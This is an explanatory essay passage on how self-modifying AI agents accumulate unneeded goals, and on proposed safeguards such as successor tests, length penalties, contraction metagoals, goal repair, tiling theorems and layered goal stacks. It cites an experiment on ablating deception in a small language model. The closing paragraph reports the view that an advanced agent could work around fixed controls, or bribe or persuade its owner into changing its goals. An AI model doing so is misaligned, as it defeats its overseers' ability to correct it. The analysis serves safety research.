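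Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a design that does this for several tests. A candidate replaces its parent only if it meets these conditions, among others:

- It performs better than its parent on held-out tasks by at least a set amount.
- Its safety score reaches a fixed minimum.
- Its risk score exceeds its parent's by no more than a set amount.
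- It gains only approved permissions, and its developers can still restore the previous version.

The candidate can't change the thresholds or the tests. The safety minimum is fixed, like the standard of 95, but the risk condition compares the candidate with its parent. If each version could add half a point of risk, twenty versions could add ten points. A fixed ceiling on risk would limit the total.

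### Removing what earlier versions added

Suppose an agent gains *a* barnacles in each generation, and an inspection has a probability *r* of removing each one it already has. Starting from none, the average number after *n* generations is

$$N_n = \frac{a}{r}\bigl(1-(1-r)^n\bigr)$$

The number of unneeded goals settles at *a*/*r*, where *a* is the number added per generation and *r* is the chance of removing each old one in a generation. At that level, removals balance additions. With two added per generation and a 5 per cent chance of removing each old one, the number settles at 40.

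| Generation | Average with 5% removal | Number with no removal |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20.5 | 28 |
| 45 | 36 | 90 |
| 100 | 39.8 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 2,000 |

The formula assumes that an inspection can remove any barnacle, but agents in the 2013 model normally keep the ones that alter their choices. Suppose one addition in twenty alters choices and nothing removes it. The number of redundant barnacles settles at 38, but after a thousand generations the agent also has 100 choice-altering ones. During the first few dozen generations, someone who counted only the total might think the inspections were working, even though the number of harmful barnacles was growing steadily. To remove those, people would have to inspect the agent using the original goal and be able to overrule the current version.

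An inspector also has to recognise what is redundant, and no program can do this in every case. Suppose we add to the agent's goal the requirement that a given computer program *P* would run forever if started. This requirement is redundant if *P* would run forever, and impossible to meet if *P* would eventually stop. A program that could always recognise redundant requirements could therefore determine whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

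An agent can avoid this problem by keeping to designs it can check. For example, it might allow only requirements about 20 yes-or-no features of a trip, such as whether the trip includes a ferry. These features have about a million combinations, so a computer can test them all to see whether a requirement ever makes a difference. Sixty features have more than a billion billion combinations, and testing a billion per second would take over 36 years. Better methods would often be much faster, but the agent would have to reject any design it couldn't check in time, including some useful ones.

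### When a deleted goal comes back

Removal may also be temporary, if Goertzel is right that some systems regenerate deleted goals. In *Goals That Grow Back*, from July 2026, he proposes testing this by copying the system into a sandbox, where it can do no outside harm, and damaging the goal in controlled ways. Researchers could delete the goal's written statement, erase the memories that support it or cut its links to action, and then time the recovery. He defines a goal's "regenerative depth" as the amount and kind of damage from which it can recover.

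Goertzel wants this measure for values that people hope a system will keep, but it would be equally useful for barnacles. If three in five deleted barnacles grew back, the effective removal rate would fall from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, and the total would settle at 100 instead of 40. An inspector would also have to find and remove whatever was regenerating them, such as a set of old memories.

Goertzel describes this as a test that researchers could run now, but reports no measurements. A small experiment with a different aim shows how a removed behaviour can return. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters. "Deception" here meant giving a false answer when a prompt called for one, so it was closer to a skill than a goal. In each of ten cycles, he disabled up to 50 internal features that were more active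 on false statements than on true ones, then trained the model on false statements for five rounds.

The model's deception score dropped sharply after each removal, but the training brought it back to its starting level or higher. The score did not trend downward over the ten cycles. Meanwhile, the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting ordinary text, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

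Kapelko deliberately retrained the behaviour each time, so this doesn't show that deleted goals return on their own. Most of the rise in perplexity also came during this retraining. He points out that he didn't disable random features for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from removing deception in particular. But the result is relevant to an agent that keeps learning from its old records. If those records contain many examples of avoiding ferries, training on them could restore the ban after the agent deletes it.

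### Charging for the length of the goal

Instead of inspecting each addition, designers could penalise long goals. Suppose an agent scores each successor by its utility minus a charge of λ points for every symbol in its goal description. If its length is *ℓ*, its score is *U* − λ*ℓ*. As long as no successor scores lower than its parent, the length after *n* generations obeys

$$\ell_n \le \ell_0 + \frac{U_{\max} - U_0}{\lambda}$$

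With a penalty on length, the description can grow only if the extra length comes with higher utility, and utility has a maximum. If utility *U* starts at 90 and can't exceed 100, a penalty of 0.1 points per symbol limits total growth to 100 symbols over any number of generations.

Comparing a successor with its parent works here because the rule never allows the score to fall. If each version could score slightly less than its parent, the length could grow without limit. The formula also requires *U* to have a maximum, so it sets no limit for an agent that can always collect more of what it wants.

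The penalty discourages useless additions, but it doesn't guarantee that the extra 100 symbols will be useful. The words "no ferries" take up ten symbols and incur a penalty of 1 point. The ban would be rejected if a designer proposed it alone, but it would pass if it came with an improvement worth 2 points.

The penalty can also delete parts of the goal that mattered. Suppose the school-run program's goal includes a clause that a seriously ill child must go to hospital first. The clause has 60 symbols, so the penalty subtracts 6 points. The clause is needed on one trip in a thousand, when ignoring it would lose 100 points, so it saves an average of 0.1 points per trip. A successor without the clause therefore scores 5.9 points higher. The penalty was meant to stop additions, but here it causes goal drift by removing a clause that is rarely needed. Length penalties in genetic programming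 can likewise reject real improvements, but here the loss affects the goal itself.

A safer rule would use length only to choose between goals that the agent has proved equivalent. It would remove statements about prime numbers and keep the hospital clause. But it would limit only the length of the goal's description, so it would not force the agent to drop an even-number rule that had already become part of its goal.

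The length of a goal also depends on the language it is written in. A self-modifying agent could define a single symbol that means "use no ferries and make a trillion marbles". It could also move a requirement out of the goal file and into the code that reads the file, or replace a long list of requirements with an instruction to follow another file. To prevent this, designers would have to keep the language fixed and penalize the length of everything that affects how the agent reads its goal. But much of that code may grow for good reasons, so the penalty would also discourage improvements unrelated to unneeded goals.

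### Making goal revisions converge

Another approach lets the agent revise its goals but makes the revisions settle down. In mathematics, a contraction is a rule that reduces the distance between any two points to at most *k* times what it was, for some fixed *k* less than 1. If the points are possible goals, two agents with different goals that apply the same rule end up with more similar ones. Under suitable conditions, the contraction mapping theorem guarantees that repeated revision leads towards the same goal from any starting point. This goal is called the rule's fixed point because the rule leaves it unchanged.

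In practice, each revision may also contain an error of up to *d*. If *D*ₙ is the distance from the fixed point after *n* revisions, then

$$D_{n+1} \le kD_n + d$$

and therefore

$$D_n \le k^nD_0 + d\,\frac{1-k^n}{1-k}$$

As *n* grows, the limit approaches *d*/(1 − *k*), which is 0.1 when *k* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.01. With those values, an agent that starts at a distance of 0.5 is within 0.24 after ten revisions and within about 0.10 after fifty. If *k* were 1, each revision could add another 0.01, so the distance could grow without limit.

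But the fixed point need not be the original goal. Suppose *w* measures how much the vaccine agent values marbles, and each revision changes it to 0.9*w* + 0.05. This is a contraction with *k* = 0.9, and its fixed point is 0.5. The original agent had no interest in marbles, so *w* starts at 0. It rises to 0.05, then 0.095, and approaches 0.5. The contraction has created a barnacle, and if someone resets *w* to 0, further revisions will raise it toward 0.5 again.

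If each revision changed *w* to 0.9*w*, the fixed point would be 0 and the interest in marbles would fade. Someone designing such a rule for a whole goal system would need a reliable record of the original goal, just as they would if they were judging every successor by that goal.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving an agent a goal about its own goals, which he calls a metagoal. In his simplest version, the metagoal tells the agent to make each change to its goals smaller than the last, by a factor *c* below 1. If *G*ₙ is the goal after *n* changes and *d*(*x*, *y*) is the distance between two goals, the rule is

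$$d(G_{n+1},G_n) < c\,d(G_n,G_{n-1})$$

If the agent follows this rule exactly and its first change is *s*, the goal's total movement can't exceed *s*/(1 − *c*). With *s* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.9, the goal can move at most 0.5 from where it started. With *c* = 0.99, the limit is 5, which is useless when the largest possible distance is 1.

Goertzel expects that in practice the changes will settle into small, steady fluctuations rather than shrink to nothing, because the environment and the agent's own thinking keep disturbing its goals. The goal could still drift far from the original, since the rule only compares each change with the previous one. A hundred changes of 0.01 could cancel out, but if they all went in the same direction, the goal would move a distance of 1.

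He argues that a system following the metagoal would nevertheless behave like a contraction on average, but he calls his proofs rough sketches. He also lists ways the argument could fail. The measure of distance may leave out whatever is changing, as the list of inland trips leaves out ferries. A rare event may cause one very large change. Self-modifications that the metagoal doesn't cover may gradually weaken its influence. In more flexible versions, the agent can also revise the metagoal and the measure of distance, as long as those changes shrink too.

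Goertzel sometimes aims to keep goals fixed, but he also describes "moderated goal evolution", in which goals may change by up to a set amount in each period. This slows the change, but goals can still move any distance given enough time. With a limit of 0.01 per month, an agent's goals could move a distance of 1 in just over eight years. The slow pace would give people time to notice and object, but that would help only if they were checking and could still correct the agent.

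### Repairing goals between changes

In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel extends this work to accidental damage, such as forgetting, corrupted data and tampering. He uses a measure of how far a system is from securely holding its goal. Changes and damage raise this measure, and the system's repair processes lower it. It stays below a fixed limit if each period of repair undoes more than the next round of changes and damage adds. Otherwise, the system can lose the goal in a finite number of steps, each of which looks harmless.

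Suppose that between one change and the next, repair halves the distance, and each round of changes and damage adds at most 0.06. The distance then approaches a limit of 0.06/(1 − 0.5), or 0.12. If repair has twice as long, only a quarter of the distance remains, and the limit falls to 0.08. The designers could instead keep the limit at 0.12 and allow each round to add 0.09. Goertzel concludes that the size of a safe change depends partly on how much time the system has to recover before the next one.

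He thinks a system needs both this repair and a checkpoint that vets deliberate changes. Without repair, ordinary wear slowly erodes the system's values, and without the checkpoint, a single large change can destroy them. The checkpoint should therefore take the system's current condition into account and, if the system hasn't yet recovered from earlier damage, reject some changes it would otherwise allow.

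This could keep a goal stable without keeping it free of barnacles. If the goal already includes a demand for marbles when repair begins, the repair processes will restore that demand too. A reader commenting on the essay similarly objects that the dial can detect movement away from the present goal but can't show whether the movement is damage or a justified correction. Repair might therefore undo a correction as if it were damage. It protects against barnacles only if people have chosen the right goal to restore.

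### Removing the motive to change

The tiling results in *Understanding Trust* describe conditions in which an agent has no reason to rewrite itself. They don't require the agent's goals to converge. Demski and colleagues say that one version of an agent trusts another if the first doesn't prefer to modify the second when given the opportunity. Their agents maximise the expected value of a fixed utility function *u* and choose a response to each possible observation.

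An ordinary maximiser can have a reason to change how it makes decisions. Suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). But after heads, paying would only lose the agent $10, so an ordinary maximiser refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

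The agents in *Understanding Trust* use updateless decision theory, which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent pays the $10 anyway, so it does not need to rewrite itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses all its responses in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any rewrite that would change its later behaviour, there is an equally good plan that produces the same behaviour without the rewrite. They find this unsatisfying because no part of the agent has to trust another, and a powerful agent couldn't realistically make all its choices at once.

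Their main theorem covers a version that chooses one response at a time. It makes these assumptions:

- Each self-modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and can't force further modifications.
- Making the modification is worth the same as appearing to make it and then giving the same response anyway.
- When the agent relies on its later self to choose well, it expects to do at least as well as with the best pair of responses it could choose now.
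- Choosing the later response separately gives the same answer as choosing both responses together.
- The agent knows that its later self will use the same decision rule, although it needn't know what that self will choose.

If *a*ₘ is any self-modifying action, the theorem says that

$$E[u \mid a_m] \le \max_{a\ \text{not self-modifying}} E[u \mid a]$$

In words, no self-modification has a higher expected utility than the best action that leaves the agent as it is.

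The result removes the agent's incentive to change but doesn't exclude barnacles, because the two sides can be equal. Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, this one may still rewrite itself to prefer the plan that turns a hospital's glass into marbles, since doing so loses no utility as measured by *u*. If it also followed Hibbard's strict-gain rule, it would never modify itself under these assumptions, so it would never acquire a new barnacle.

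But under these assumptions, an agent also gains nothing from better or faster code, because only its outward behaviour matters and it can already choose that behaviour without a rewrite. Real agents rewrite themselves largely because they have limited time and computing power. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that picks up an unneeded goal by adopting a faster program.

Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and call the restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe". They are also uneasy about how well the agent must estimate the value of its later choices. They compare the agent to a chess player who doesn't know her next move but knows exactly how good it will be.

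### Allowing for error

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an extension, relaxes that assumption. It is an undated manuscript on the website of a mathematics PhD student who gives his name there only as Ed. He is probably Kapelko, because he lists a paper on cyclic ablation among his projects. Nobody appears to have reviewed the proofs independently.

The manuscript first allows an error of up to ε when the agent estimates the value of relying on its later choice. If the other assumptions hold, the agent can then prefer a self-modification by at most ε. Errors in the other steps add to this limit but don't multiply it. For an agent that learns from experience, the manuscript argues that, under further conditions, the average preference for self-modification tends to zero over time.

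An agent's average rate of mistakes can tend to zero even if it never stops making them. Suppose it makes one mistake in each of rounds 1, 4, 9 and so on through the square numbers. It makes 100 mistakes in the first 10,000 rounds, a rate of 1 per cent, and 1,000 in the first million, a rate of 0.1 per cent. If some of those mistakes add unneeded goals that later versions of the agent protect, those goals can still accumulate.

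One of the manuscript's results drops several assumptions about the environment by having the agent explore. The agent must keep trying every relevant combination of responses, though less and less often. It can do this without changing itself irreversibly, because it can test what a modification would make it do. However, the tiling argument in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* fails if the agent takes exploratory steps.

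The manuscript still assumes that each self-modification fixes only one response and that the modified agent keeps the same system of beliefs. It leaves open what happens if a successor has different beliefs. That case matters most for an agent that redesigns itself, since such a successor may understand the same goal differently.

### A stack of goals that can only get narrower

Yang proposes a more practical structure, in which an agent's goals form five layers. The design includes a version of the rule that keeps the original goal safe in the 2013 model: lower layers "may narrow but not override higher layers". For the school-run program, the layers might look like this:

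| Layer | Content in Yang's design | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *G*₀ | Safety rules that the agent can't change | Don't endanger anyone |
| *G*₁ | Founding mission | Drive the family where they need to go |
| *G*₂ | Owner's goal | Get the children to school by nine |
| *G*₃ | Improvement goal based on experience | Reduce delays by avoiding Mill Lane |
| *G*₄ | Current task | Make this morning's trip |

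The rule about layers prevents a lower layer from permitting something that a higher one forbids. It still allows a lower layer to narrow a goal by accepting fewer of the outcomes that satisfy it, as when *G* becomes *G* ∩ *B*. A ban on ferries narrows the owner's goal, as does a rule about left turns. The rule about layers therefore allows barnacles, including a combination that rules out every trip.

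Yang limits this with other conditions. An agent may automatically adopt only subgoals that stay within its existing goals, add no permissions, have measurable success criteria, have a time or budget limit, and are reversible. The owner must approve changes to the founding mission, the privacy policy or the agent's effect on the outside world, among other things. An agent that wanted a trillion marbles should therefore have to ask the owner before buying glass.

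A time limit is especially useful because it removes barnacles without anyone having to recognise them. If an agent adopts two new requirements per generation and each expires after 20 generations, it never has more than 40 in force. But the expiry date does nothing if the agent can renew a requirement because its current goals include it. The agent would have to justify each renewal by the higher layers alone, such as by showing that avoiding Mill Lane still gets the children to school sooner.

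Yang's condition also allows a limit on budget instead of time. A budget limit would restrain a demand for marbles but not a ban on ferries, which could stay in force for years without using any budget while the family lives inland.

Requiring subgoals to be reversible addresses a weakness of the 2013 agents, which wouldn't approve a successor with fewer restrictions. In Yang's design, separate systems hold the earlier versions, the permissions and the shutdown controls, so the owner can restore an earlier version even if the current one would reject it. This helps only after someone has noticed the problem. Performance tests might reveal a restriction that made the children late, but they wouldn't reveal the ferry ban unless they included an island.

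The 2024 metagoals paper gives reasons to doubt that such outside controls would hold. Goertzel expects that if only some parts of a system are fixed, the system will find ways for its adaptable parts to work around them. He also thinks an advanced system could ask, bribe or negotiate with people to change whatever it can't change itself. Yang addresses direct tampering by putting the controls under a separate administrator and, for high-risk systems, on a separate machine or behind some other security boundary. But the owner can still approve a new mission, so an agent could add a goal to the upper layers by persuading the owner to accept it. Neither proposal has experimental results that settle this disagreement, and Yang says his design has not yet been built.
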